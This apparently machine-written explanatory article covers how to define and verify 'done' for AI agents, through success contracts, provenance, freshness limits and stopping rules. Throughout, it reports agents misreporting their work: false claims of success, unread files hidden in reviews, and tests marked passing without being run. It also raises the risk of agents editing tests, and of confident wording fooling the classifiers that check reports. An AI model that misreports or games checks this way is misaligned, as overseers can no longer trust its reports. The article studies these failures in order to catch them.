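# Defining and verifying "done" for AI agents: success contracts, provenance tags, freshness limits and stopping when a source fails

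## An agent's claim to be finished, and what could confirm it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading what they return. Typical jobs include changing a flight booking, issuing a refund, fixing a program or searching a company's records. A person states the goal, usually in a sentence or two, and the agent works until it stops and reports a result. The report may be wrong, or it may be accurate but describe something other than what the person meant. Verifying completion therefore requires deciding beforehand what must be true at the end of the task and checking afterwards whether it is true.

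The basic loop that runs an agent doesn't check whether the work is done. A language model only produces text, so other software has to carry out any operation it requests, such as a database query or a file write. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains that the model emits a structured request, known as a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments. The surrounding software runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. It repeats this cycle for as long as the model's replies contain tool calls, and leaves the loop when a reply ends for any other reason, such as a final answer, a length limit or a refusal. Unless somebody adds a test for completion, the task ends when the model stops calling tools.

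### Report, trace and environment state

A developer asked a browser agent built on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B language model to log in to a practice website. The developer had decided beforehand, without telling the agent, that the run would count as a success if the final page showed a "Logout" link where it had shown "Login". The agent entered the username and password and clicked the Login button, which logged it in. It correctly observed that a Logout link was present and that this indicated a successful login, but gave this as the reason for its next step, which was to click the link. That logged it out and brought back the Login link. No error message appeared during the run, and the agent ended by reporting, "Login link is present, indicating a successful login."

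Mistral Small, a model from the French company Mistral AI, made almost the same observation on the same page and stopped there. The Llama agent read the page correctly after its third step but kept acting when it had nothing left to do. It did so in 34 of 89 runs, and the share ranged from 10% to 60% between sessions. When the developer put three dummy links at the top of the page, which moved Logout from first place to fourth, the error did not occur in any of 26 further runs, although the agent had learned nothing about recognising the end of a task. One person designed, ran and wrote up this test, and the company that served the model has since withdrawn it, so the rates are weak evidence about agents in general. The single run is still a clear example of a case where three things that usually agree did not.

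The agent's report is what it tells the person who set the task, in this case that the login succeeded. The trace is the ordered record of its tool calls and their results, and here it contains four actions, the last a click on Logout. The environment state is what is true in the systems the agent acts on, whatever the agent reports, and here nobody was logged in.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a flight booking to distinguish trace from state. An agent may end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Anthropic's "transcript" includes the model's reasoning and messages as well as its calls and their results. The narrower trace, which contains only the calls and results, is more useful for checking because software other than the model can record it.

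Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses the term false success for cases where an agent reports completion but the environment state contradicts it. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and sent a $686 refund to the customer's card, but the database has no record of either. In an honest failure, the agent admits that it could not do the job or hands the customer to a person. This also leaves the task undone, but it prompts someone to act, whereas after a false success the customer believes the matter is closed and the refund never arrives. False successes made up 616 of the 1,730 failed customer-service runs in Advani's sample.

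Agents also sometimes reach the goal without recognising it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) documents this among embodied agents, which move about and handle objects. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal in 399 episodes but did not close with a report in 201 of them. Most of its actions after reaching the goal were further navigation. Gemini-3.1-Pro had only 4 such episodes. In the login run, the agent made both errors when it carried on past the goal, undid it, and then reported success.

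When an agent's report disagrees with the actual state of a system, a checker needs to know where to look. Salesforce, the business-software company, gives the example of a refund, which one would confirm by inspecting the billing system, not by rereading the chat. The billing system is then the primary source, meaning the one that the terms of the task designate as the authority for a value. Choosing this source takes some care, because a screen can show a confirmation that the underlying records don't support. Anthropic notes that WebArena, a collection of browser tasks, checks the back-end records to see that an order exists rather than relying on the confirmation page alone.

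Checking the final state is not always enough either. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) includes a task in which the agent must set the access permissions on a directory. An agent can set the permissions correctly and still have opened a credentials file that the task put off limits, which only the record of its actions would show.

### Why a loose goal has several endings

Environment state can confirm completion only if someone has decided which state counts. Ordinary requests often leave this open, sometimes because a single verb is ambiguous. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when to hold back, describes five cases with such verbs. To "finalize" a message may mean to save it or to send it. To "reconcile" may mean to point out differences or to change something. The models sometimes picked the harmless reading. Claude Opus saved the message without sending it, and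 GPT-4o treated "reconcile" as a request for information. No model in the five cases told the user that there was a choice to make. In another case, the request left out the year for a World Bank figure, the environment held records for several years, and Gemini 3 Flash used 2020 without comment. These cases were hand-picked and can't establish a rate, but they show that a safe outcome is not evidence that the agent noticed the ambiguity.

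*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when the available information is not enough to settle on one reading. A request with two possible readings can therefore be clear in one setting and unclear in another. A colleague of ten years may know exactly what "finalize" means in that office, but an agent without this background has to assume what the requester intends before it can act.

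Huang and colleagues measured the harm the assumption does. They wrote each of 48 computer tasks in a full version and in six others that blurred or removed part of the goal, the context or the constraints. For example, a request to count the lines in a file became a request for a suitable summary when the goal was blurred, and named only the file when the goal was removed. Five models attempted every version in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools), for 20,160 runs. They graded every run against the original intention. Agents completed the task in 77.0% of runs with the full wording, 25.9% with an ambiguous goal and 13.8% with a missing goal.

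Those drops overstate the agents' fault. An agent that wrote a sensible summary of the file would still fail because the grader was looking for a line count. An agent that paused to ask a question got no reply, so its run could count as incomplete. To estimate the effect of these unanswered questions, Huang and colleagues gave every run that had asked one the average result of the same model and harness on the full wording. Completion then rises to 38.0% with a missing goal and 32.5% with an ambiguous goal. Most of the loss therefore remains, and it comes from runs where the agent never asked.

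The results for missing constraints are in one way more troubling, because a check of task completion alone would have found no problem. When the request left out a restriction, completion stayed at 77.5%, as high as with the full wording, but no run both finished the task and respected the restriction. Nobody could expect the agents to obey a rule they had not seen.

The gap is even harder to see when the product is a written answer. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three research agents, which search the literature and write long reports. They gave the agents complete questions and then versions without the scope, the exact technical terms or the asker's preferences. The vaguer questions led to reports that met the asker's needs less well, but for the two agents whose citations Wen and colleagues could test, the cited documents supported the claims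 about as well as before. The agents seldom asked for the missing detail and instead filled it in from what they had learned in training. A report can therefore be well sourced and still answer a different question from the one the asker had in mind.

It would be unfair to blame all of this on careless users, because people often find out what they wanted by looking at what they got. Wen and colleagues also collected two weeks of conversations from three junior researchers and examined the questions they reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording contained information missing from the first. Three people are a small sample, but the pattern is familiar.

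### The supplier question

In an invented example, a manager at a small firm tells an agent at 09:00 on a Friday to "make sure we can pay our suppliers today". The agent can query a bank service, the primary source for the firm's cash, and a payables database, the primary source for its unpaid invoices. The bank service shows €412,000. The database lists 140 invoices due that day, totalling €405,000. The firm also keeps a €20,000 reserve that it does not spend on suppliers.

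Cash less the reserve is €412,000 − €20,000 = €392,000, and the invoices come to €405,000, so the right answer is "no, €13,000 short".

The manager's sentence does not mention the reserve. An agent that doesn't know about it will compare €412,000 with €405,000 and report that the firm can pay, with €7,000 to spare. Both figures would be accurate and come from the proper systems. The reserve is the kind of unstated constraint that agents missed in Huang and colleagues' runs.

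Other words in the request are just as ambiguous. "Make sure" might mean only checking, or it might include dealing with a shortfall, such as by moving money or holding back some invoices. "Can pay" might mean that the cash is there or that the bank's payment system is working. In this example, the manager wants the agent to check and report the answer without moving any money. A correct "no" therefore counts as success, even though "make sure" suggests that the job ends with a yes.

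A checker can verify a login by looking for the change it makes to the environment. Answering the supplier question leaves the bank account and the invoices unchanged, so the agent's answer is its only output. To confirm that answer, a checker has to go back to the two primary sources and repeat the comparison under the right rule.

A success contract is a written, versioned statement that fixes, before the run, what must be true for the task to count as done, what evidence the agent must supply, and when the agent must stop. It has four parts.

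- Conditions are clauses that a checker can judge true or false, for instance that the answer compares cash less the reserve with all invoices due that day.
- Provenance is a record of the source and the tool call behind each value, so that the €412,000 leads back to the bank service and not to somebody's spreadsheet.
- Freshness is a limit on how old a value may be when the agent uses it, because Thursday's balance may not be Friday's.
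- Stopping rules name the circumstances in which the agent must halt and tell someone, such as a bank service that does not respond.

Anthropic proposes that evaluation tasks should be worded so that two experts in the field, working independently, would reach the same verdict of pass or fail. The same test suits the conditions. "Make sure we can pay our suppliers today" would fail it, because two experts could disagree on whether the answer "yes, with €7,000 to spare" passes, and each could defend the verdict from the manager's words.

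### Who decides that the task is done

Even when a contract is well written, someone or something has to compare the result with its terms at the end of the run. There are three views on who or what should do this.

One approach is to let the agent decide whether it is finished and to focus on making its report honest. In the supplier case, the manager would act on the agent's own statement that the firm is €13,000 short.

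A second view is that code should decide whether the agent is finished, by comparing the environment state with conditions that people set in advance. A script would query the bank service and the payables database, repeat the subtraction and accept or reject the agent's answer.

Under the third view, a separate judge should decide whether the agent completed the task. The judge may be an accountable person or a second language model, called a model judge. A colleague in the finance department or the model judge would review the agent's answer and the evidence for it before the manager relied on either.

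## First view: rely on the agent's report and make it honest

The simplest way to learn whether an agent has finished is to ask it. This takes almost no extra work, because the agent writes a report anyway. Somebody has to write a script to check refunds, and that script checks only refunds, whereas an agent can report on any task a person can describe. It can even report on tasks nobody has a test for, such as whether a summary covers the important points of a long file. An agent can also disclose things that nobody could learn from the final state, such as that it skipped a file or had to guess what "finalize" meant.

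People who hold this view also expect reports to improve. If training can make them honest enough, separate checks will eventually not be worth the effort for the errors they catch. For that to happen, the agent has to recognize what matters as well as report what it knows.

### Training a model to admit shortcuts

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output, called a confession, after its answer. In the confession, the model lists every explicit or implicit instruction that the answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed each one, and notes where it was unsure.

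Ordinary training scores an answer on correctness, helpfulness, style and other qualities at once, so a model can sometimes gain reward for an answer that only looks right. In confession training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that took a shortcut can therefore admit it without losing reward.

In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model could not count reliably, so it put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as if it had counted. In its confession, it marked the requirement as not met and noted that the first sentence did not seem to have 12 words.

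Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, including those where the model obeyed, so the share of breaches that went unconfessed is higher. For example, if the model broke instructions in 40% of cases, it would have failed to confess 11% of its breaches.

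OpenAI got a more encouraging result in another experiment, where it deliberately scored both the answers and the confessions with a weak grader that the model could fool. As training went on, the answers scored higher with the weak grader and lower with a stronger one, but the confessions became more accurate. By the end, the model admitted nearly every failure to comply. OpenAI's explanation, which it presents as an assumption, is that a truthful account backed by evidence is easier to produce than a coherent false one. If that is right, the method can work on tasks where nobody knows whether the model complied, which is most real tasks.

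OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used little computation for it. When confessions failed, it was almost always because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake, which is a more serious limit for judging when a task is done. In the supplier example, an agent that did not know about the reserve would honestly but wrongly answer "yes", and its confession, also honest, would give the manager no reason to worry.

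### How often a failed run ends in a claim of success

Advani measured false success in published runs of tau2-bench, a customer service simulation in which a second language model plays the customer and code compares the final state with the correct one. Of the 9,876 runs, which came from eight model families, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "all set" counted as a claim of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" as an admission of failure. Messages with both or neither were classed as ambiguous. Human labels for 200 of the messages agreed with this sorting 91.5% of the time.

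False successes made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 48% in retail, but only 3% in telecom. A manager reading a report of success instead needs to know how often such reports are false. The 616 false successes were 6.2% of all runs. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of the claims were false.

The second set of runs came from AppWorld, a collection of tasks in simulated personal apps such as email, payments and music. Its coding agents enter "success" or "fail" in a database field instead of writing a closing message, and tests then check what changed in the apps. Two of the four agent designs always enter "success" when they finish, so Advani excluded them, along with runs that ended without an entry. The remaining 1,879 runs had all failed, but the agent had entered "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%).

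The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer can check the state independently, while in airline and retail only the agent can change the records. Agents may therefore report more honestly when somebody can contradict them, which would weaken the case for dropping outside checks. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only domain with such a customer, differs from the others in further ways and supplied just 15 false successes.

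Some of the gap between AppWorld and tau2-bench comes from how failures were counted. AppWorld agents report their status in a field with only two possible entries, while a tau2-bench agent's final message can be ambiguous. Excluding the ambiguous failures raises tau2-bench's share of false successes to about 54% in airline and 63% in retail. The AppWorld models were also older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, while the tau2-bench runs included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

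The rate of false success also varied by task. Agents falsely claimed success in 94.5% of their failures on AppWorld's Spotify tasks, which mostly involve reading data, and in 65.2% on its Amazon tasks, where they must place an order or make a payment. The rate was 88.2% on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. These differences don't show that coding agents are generally less honest than customer-service agents.

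### Claims about unfinished work

Advani's method catches agents that failed a task with a checkable result. The first view is most attractive when a task has no such result, as when someone asks an agent to read a set of files and report any problems. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on five reviews of this kind, including a security audit of a billing service, a check of mathematical proofs and a decision on whether to release a payments service. The files always fitted into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line tools. The agents were asked to report how they had scoped the review.

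A script counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it appeared in the results of the agent's tool calls. Even under this generous rule, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. A model judge then received the agent's report and the list of untouched files. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything; in 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted it. Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it makes the false claim or omits the gap. By that definition, the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

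An honesty rule has to cover omissions as well as false statements. Grok-4.6 made the explicit false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete reviews, but in 65.9% it did not mention the gap. A rule that only forbade false statements would allow most of those reports. In the supplier example, it would also allow the agent to read part of the list of 140 invoices, add up what it had read and give the manager the result without saying that the total was partial.

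These gaps led agents to miss defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers at least knew that the files still needed checking.

The rates don't describe everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed them mainly against Claude Opus. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of developers' real sessions with coding agents. One researcher compared each report with the agent's records and another verified the labels. They found at least one claim that the records contradicted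 or did not support in 162 reports (37.24%). The developers had chosen to log their sessions in public repositories, so company projects may look different. Yang and colleagues also could not settle every claim from the records.

The study also examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a developer challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the main repository instead of the contributor's copy, so the pull request the developer wanted to update had not changed.

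In another case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the production service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was genuine, but its result named an older version of the code, and the agent took it as evidence about the new one. Later checks found the old process still running and the new build not yet started. A written condition would have caught the error only if it named the version as well as requiring a healthy service.

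Mistakes like these reduce the saving that makes reports attractive. After a developer challenged a claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded response and execution time (median 5.6 minutes). Some of that time went into finishing work the agent had already reported as done.

### Catching a false report before anyone relies on it

A defender of the first view could accept these figures and still base the decision on the agent's report, adding only an inexpensive filter for suspicious reports. The obvious candidate is a model judge. Advani gave five model judges 295 tau2-bench runs, under five prompts, and asked whether the agent had completed the task.

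Advani scored the judges by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best result, 0.640, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Supplying the full task specification did not improve on it (0.632). The judges gave too much weight to tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs with confident closing language 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs with an admission of failure, regardless of what had happened.

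Advani got better results with much simpler software, small statistical classifiers trained on the words and word pairs in each run. They scored about 0.83 on tasks absent from the training data. If a person had time to review 10% of the runs, the classifier's selection would contain 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge's, though half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms.

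A more basic weakness is that the classifiers learn from runs that someone has already labelled by checking the environment state, which is the kind of check the first view is meant to make unnecessary. They also transfer poorly between domains. When classifiers were trained on airline runs and tested on retail, or the reverse, their scores fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, although 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain recovered most of the loss. Agents might also learn to phrase their reports in ways that mislead the classifiers. When Advani rewrote honest admissions in a confident style, the verdicts of classifiers and judges flipped in roughly 20–25% of cases.

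The AppWorld comparison is a poor test of the judges, although the gap there is even larger, with 0.95 for the classifiers and at most 0.54 for the judges. All the AppWorld runs had failed, and the score measured how well a judge separated false successes from honest failures. But the prompt asked whether the agent had completed its task, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored about 0.5. The tau2-bench result doesn't have this problem, though it comes from models that are now old and could read only the transcript, not the database.

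Yang and colleagues asked their judge a narrower question, whether the agent's records support each claim in its report. The judge, FaithDetector, uses GPT-6 Astra to separate the claims and check each one against the records, guided by a list of common errors. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught 59.7% when simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. These figures aren't comparable with Advani's because the model is newer and the correct answers came from the same records that FaithDetector read. FaithDetector can catch a claim that goes beyond the agent's records, but it wouldn't flag the supplier agent's "yes", because nothing in that agent's records mentions a reserve.

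*MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) looks for warning signs inside the model. It defines a report as unfaithful when the agent claims or strongly implies that it completed the task, but the trace doesn't support the conclusion that it did so as required. For example, if an agent can't open the required file and uses another source, its report is faithful if it discloses the substitution and unfaithful if it lets the user believe it used the original.

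Xu and colleagues applied this definition to 3,210 runs of three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and labelled 940 of them unfaithful. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The probe calculates a risk between 0 and 1 from three inputs: the activations from the first step, where the model takes in the task; a weighted average of the activations from the two or three steps before the report; and the activations from the final step. It has learned which internal patterns accompanied the mismatches that people labelled, and it never compares the trace with the report.

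The probe reached an AUROC of 0.909 to 0.934, depending on the model, compared with 0.825 to 0.844 for the best model judge. When the risk passes 0.5 during the run, the software interrupts the agent and tells it to check its progress against the evidence it has obtained. The software can also require another check before the report goes out. With a neutral prompt, this cut unfaithful reports from 73.6% to 16.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 57.9% to 19.3% for Gemma3-12B. Adding an instruction to be honest lowered both rates further.

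Those results may overstate how well the probe detects unfaithful runs. Every unfaithful run came from an environment with a broken tool or an unavailable source, while the faithful group included all the runs in which everything worked. Part of the probe's score could therefore come from detecting tool failures. The probe also needs access to the model's activations, which customers of closed commercial models do not have, and nobody has shown that it works on models as large as those.

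### Finishing a task and knowing that it is finished

An agent can report honestly only on what it has noticed. *Done, But Not Sure* tests whether agents that reach a goal also report it correctly, using 1,000 simulated household episodes. The agent sees camera images, receives no message that an action has worked, and must end with a report. One score measures whether the goal was met in the simulator's hidden state, and the other also requires a correct final report. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes, but both reached it and reported correctly in only 37.1% and 17.4%.

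InternVL tended to carry on after reaching the goal, while Claude Sonnet 4 ended 69.9% of its episodes with a report that the hidden state contradicted. Across the ten main models, 65–88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress towards the goal. The agent may have been mistaken about the state of the room, or it may have used the report to end the episode. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases, but honesty training can be expected to help only with the second.

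One type of episode resembles the supplier question because the agent only has to answer a question, such as whether a visible object is on or off, and doesn't have to change anything. Gemini-3.1-Pro succeeded in 90.4% of these episodes, GPT-5.4 in 72.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45.6%.

In a further test, the agents were told after each action whether something had blocked their path or an object was out of reach, but never whether the task was complete. Gemini-3.1-Pro reached the goal 13.9 percentage points more often, and its rate of full success, which means reaching the goal and reporting it correctly, rose by 13.0 points. InternVL ran into far fewer obstacles, but its full success rose by only 1.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23.0 points, but it more often ran out of steps without reporting, and its full success rose by only 0.9 points. This feedback did not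 reliably improve the agents' judgment about when to stop. The rates themselves don't carry over to office agents, which, unlike the agents tested, can usually query the system they have just changed.

### Whether stronger models misreport less

The first view depends on reports improving as models do, but the companies that make the models report that newer ones are not uniformly more honest. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false. This is a different fault from falsely reporting that a task is complete. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 models, the documents that accompany a release, now score false completion claims, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours in coding work.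 *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on one of the Anthropic cards, describes 886 internal sessions in which recurring faults included skipping checks that required almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. These sources do not show whether completion reports are becoming more honest over time.

Showing a trend would require testing each model on the same tasks with the same measure. Advani's tau2-bench runs come close. In those runs, the share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Its reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked rather than checks of whether it had. But these models come from different companies and differ in much besides reasoning. *Done, But Not Sure* compares two more similar models, the thinking and ordinary variants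 of Qwen3-VL-32B. The thinking variant reached the goal less often than the ordinary one (30.7% against 39.2%) but more often both reached it and reported the result correctly (26.4% against 18.9%).

The file reviews by Smyth and colleagues let us compare models within two families, with 100 runs for each model. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Model | Touched every file | Misleading, as a share of incomplete reviews | Misleading, as a share of all runs |
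|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 82.7% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75.5% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 96.2% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 90.2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 94.9% | 56% |

Among incomplete reviews, Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on misleading reports in either family. The last column gives the first view more support. GPT-5.6-sol touched every file almost twice as often as GPT-5.6-luna and so produced fewer misleading reports, even though it was about as likely to hide a gap when it left one. Smyth and colleagues saw much the same in 1,200 further runs that either required or prohibited subagents, which are helper agents that take over part of the job. Requiring subagents raised coverage in both families, but between 83% and 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading.

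Honesty training had not solved the problem in these models either. OpenAI had trained its earlier o3 model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, which reduced its false claims. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. This doesn't show whether the training helped, because there was no version of GPT-5.6 without it for comparison. The models were also not asked for a separate confession, which might have revealed more of the gaps.

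For now, these reports give the reader little basis for judging whether the work is complete. GPT-5.6-sol reported no gaps in 97 of its 100 reviews, but in 56 of those 97 it had left at least one file unopened or unread.

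## Second view: write conditions that code can check

An agent's report matters less when other software can look up the facts. A script, for example, could have checked whether Advani's airline agent had sent the $686 refund it claimed to have sent. People who hold the second view therefore count a statement as a success condition only if it can be checked against the environment state. They say that whoever wrote a statement that fails this test should rewrite it or drop it before the run begins.

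The evaluation also has to run outside the agent, because if an agent tests its own work, the verdict is still only the agent's report. The checking code needs its own access to the systems involved, and the agent must not be able to change the code, the conditions or the verdict. Smyth and colleagues' script for the file reviews relied on the tool results and ignored the agent's report. It could show that an agent had never opened a file, but not that the agent had understood the files it did open.

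### From software contracts to a feature list

Programmers have written conditions like these for decades. In Design by Contract, which Bertrand Meyer set out in the late 1980s, each routine has a precondition, which must be true before it runs, and a postcondition, which must be true when it ends. An invariant must hold throughout. For a transfer between two accounts, the precondition might be that the first account holds enough money, and the postcondition that one balance has fallen and the other has risen by the same amount. The invariant might be that no balance is negative. The caller is at fault if the precondition was false, and the routine is at fault if the precondition was true but the postcondition is false.

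Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, points out that this tradition assumes the same input always gives the same output. An agent given the same request twice may call different tools and word its answer differently. A contract for an agent therefore has to describe a set of acceptable results, and one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

Software teams that use Scrum, a way of organising work, have a looser version called the Definition of Done. The *Scrum Guide* (Schwaber and Sutherland, 2020) describes it as a formal description of the state the product must reach, and a team may not release an item that falls short of it. Agreeing on the definition early prevents arguments at the end about what "done" meant. But people still judge whether the work meets the definition, which sets a general standard of quality and doesn't cover what a particular customer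 asked for.

*Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes a more specific list. Anthropic's engineers wanted Claude to build a web application over many sessions, each with no memory of the last. A later session would sometimes see that much of the application existed and declare the project finished. The engineers therefore had the first session expand the request into a file of more than 200 features, each with test steps and a flag, initially false, showing whether it passed. Later sessions built and tested the features, but in the file they could change only the flags.

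Anthropic instructed the agent that removing or editing the tests was unacceptable. Without this restriction, an agent could pass every test by deleting a difficult feature from the list or rewriting its description to match what it had built. Anthropic also stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than an ordinary text document.

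However, this lock was only an instruction, and the agent that built a feature also set its flag. Anthropic found that Claude tended to mark features as passing without testing them properly, and did better once it had browser tools and explicit instructions to test the application as a user would. The list defined what had to be true at the end, but the agent still decided whether it was true. To satisfy the second view, a separate program would have to run the test steps and control the flags.

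### Budgets, weights and ways for a run to end

A feature list does not specify when an agent should give up. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes two agents in a research system that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. Nobody had set a spending limit or a condition for stopping, and the team learned of the loop from a $47,000 bill.

The contract has seven parts, written (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ). I is the input, O is the required output, and S is the set of skills, including tools, that the agent may use. R limits resources such as tokens (the units of text a model processes), tool calls and money, and T limits time. Φ contains the success criteria, and Ψ contains the conditions that end the run whether or not it has succeeded.

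Each success criterion is either true or false and carries a weight. The contract counts as fulfilled when the weights of the true criteria add up to at least a threshold, θ:

w₁[φ₁] + w₂[φ₂] + … + wₖ[φₖ] ≥ θ

Here [φ] is 1 if the criterion is true and 0 if it is false. Weights make sense when strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another, as with a summary's coverage and brevity. They are dangerous when every criterion is essential. Suppose the supplier contract gave a weight of 0.25 to each of four criteria: the agent queried the bank, queried the payables database, counted every invoice and respected the reserve. With a threshold of 0.75, the wrong answer "yes, with €7,000 to spare" would fulfil the contract. Rejecting that answer would take a threshold of 1, which requires every criterion to be true and so makes the weights unnecessary.

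Ye and Tan also name four terminal states for a run. A contract is fulfilled if the criteria were met, violated if the agent used up a resource first, expired if time ran out, and terminated if somebody cancelled it. These states give a manager more information than a single "finished" label, but none of them clearly fits an agent that stops because the bank service is down. The framework lists unrecoverable errors among the conditions that end a run, but reserves "terminated" for outside cancellation. The contract needs a separate state for runs where the agent was right to stop, or the log will mix good decisions with failures.

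In experiments, Ye and Tan report 90% lower token use in iterative workflows, with far less variation between runs. This supports using budgets but doesn't show whether the verdicts of success were correct. They also cite earlier work in which models often exceeded a tight token budget, which is a reason to enforce the limit in software rather than just state it in the prompt.

### Allowing for recovery

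*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) separates hard constraints, such as never disclosing personal information, from soft ones, such as keeping a professional tone. A single breach of a hard constraint breaks the contract, but after breaching a soft constraint, the agent has a fixed number of steps to correct it. The contract can specify the corrective actions.

Agents behave differently from run to run, so the contract requires a minimum probability of compliance instead of perfect compliance. Bhardwaj calls this (p, δ, k)-satisfaction. If p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, there must be at least a 95% chance that every hard constraint holds at every step of the session. There must also be at least a 95% chance that whenever the share of soft constraints being met falls below 90%, it returns to at least 90% within three steps.

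Recovery makes a large difference in long sessions. If an agent complies with probability 0.99 at each independent step, it completes 100 steps without a breach only 36.6% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If a recovery mechanism repairs 95% of breaches, the chance that no breach goes unrepaired is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%. Recovery helps only when a breach can be repaired. An agent can apologise for a rude sentence, but if the manager has promised payment because of a wrong "yes", a later correction cannot undo the promise. The essential conditions in the supplier contract therefore have to be hard.

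Bhardwaj evaluated the framework in 1,980 sessions with seven models. The main comparison used 420 of these sessions, half with a contract and half without, in which agents gave financial advice over six turns. Average compliance with hard constraints was 97.3% with contracts and 96.1% without, and the improvement was statistically significant for only two of the models.

The results for soft constraints are hard to interpret. Sessions with contracts averaged 6.15 soft violations, compared with 0.10 in sessions without them. Bhardwaj argues that the contracts exposed violations that would otherwise have been missed. But the 0.10 also came from the framework's evaluator, which checked those sessions afterwards. Either the agents with contracts broke more rules, or the evaluator did not apply the same rules in the same way to both groups and the two figures are not comparable.

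The experiment is also a poor test of the second view because a language model, rather than code, graded compliance with every constraint. That model, GPT-4o-mini, was also one of the seven tested.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compares Bhardwaj's contracts with its own system on 207 tasks in airline service, retail service and file handling. It expresses the rules as logical formulas and reports the share of tasks in which an agent broke none. With Bhardwaj's contracts, that share ranged from 52% to 93%, depending on the model and the type of task. On the airline tasks, two of the four models did worse with the contracts than with no safeguard, by two or three tasks in 50. He, Desai and colleagues had an interest in their own system doing better, but their results give little reason to think that a contract is effective just because someone has written it.

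### Missing evidence is not a zero

A contract can also go wrong when the checker treats a failed lookup as an answer. Song gives the example of a program that allocates electrical power between two data centres. The task calls for 600 kW, the record for the first site is missing, and the second site has 400 kW available. A common line of code replaces the missing value with zero, so the program reports a shortage of 200 kW. The shortage may not exist, because the first site's available power is unknown. The program would correctly give the same output if the first site really had no spare power.

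To keep the two situations apart, Song gives each piece of required evidence one of four statuses. The supplier question could produce any of them:

| Status | What happened | Supplier example |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The lookup returned a usable value | The bank service returns €412,000 |
| Empty match | The lookup worked but found nothing | The payables database lists no invoices due today |
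| Lookup error | The lookup failed | The bank service times out |
| Stale | The value is older than the contract allows | The balance dates from Thursday |

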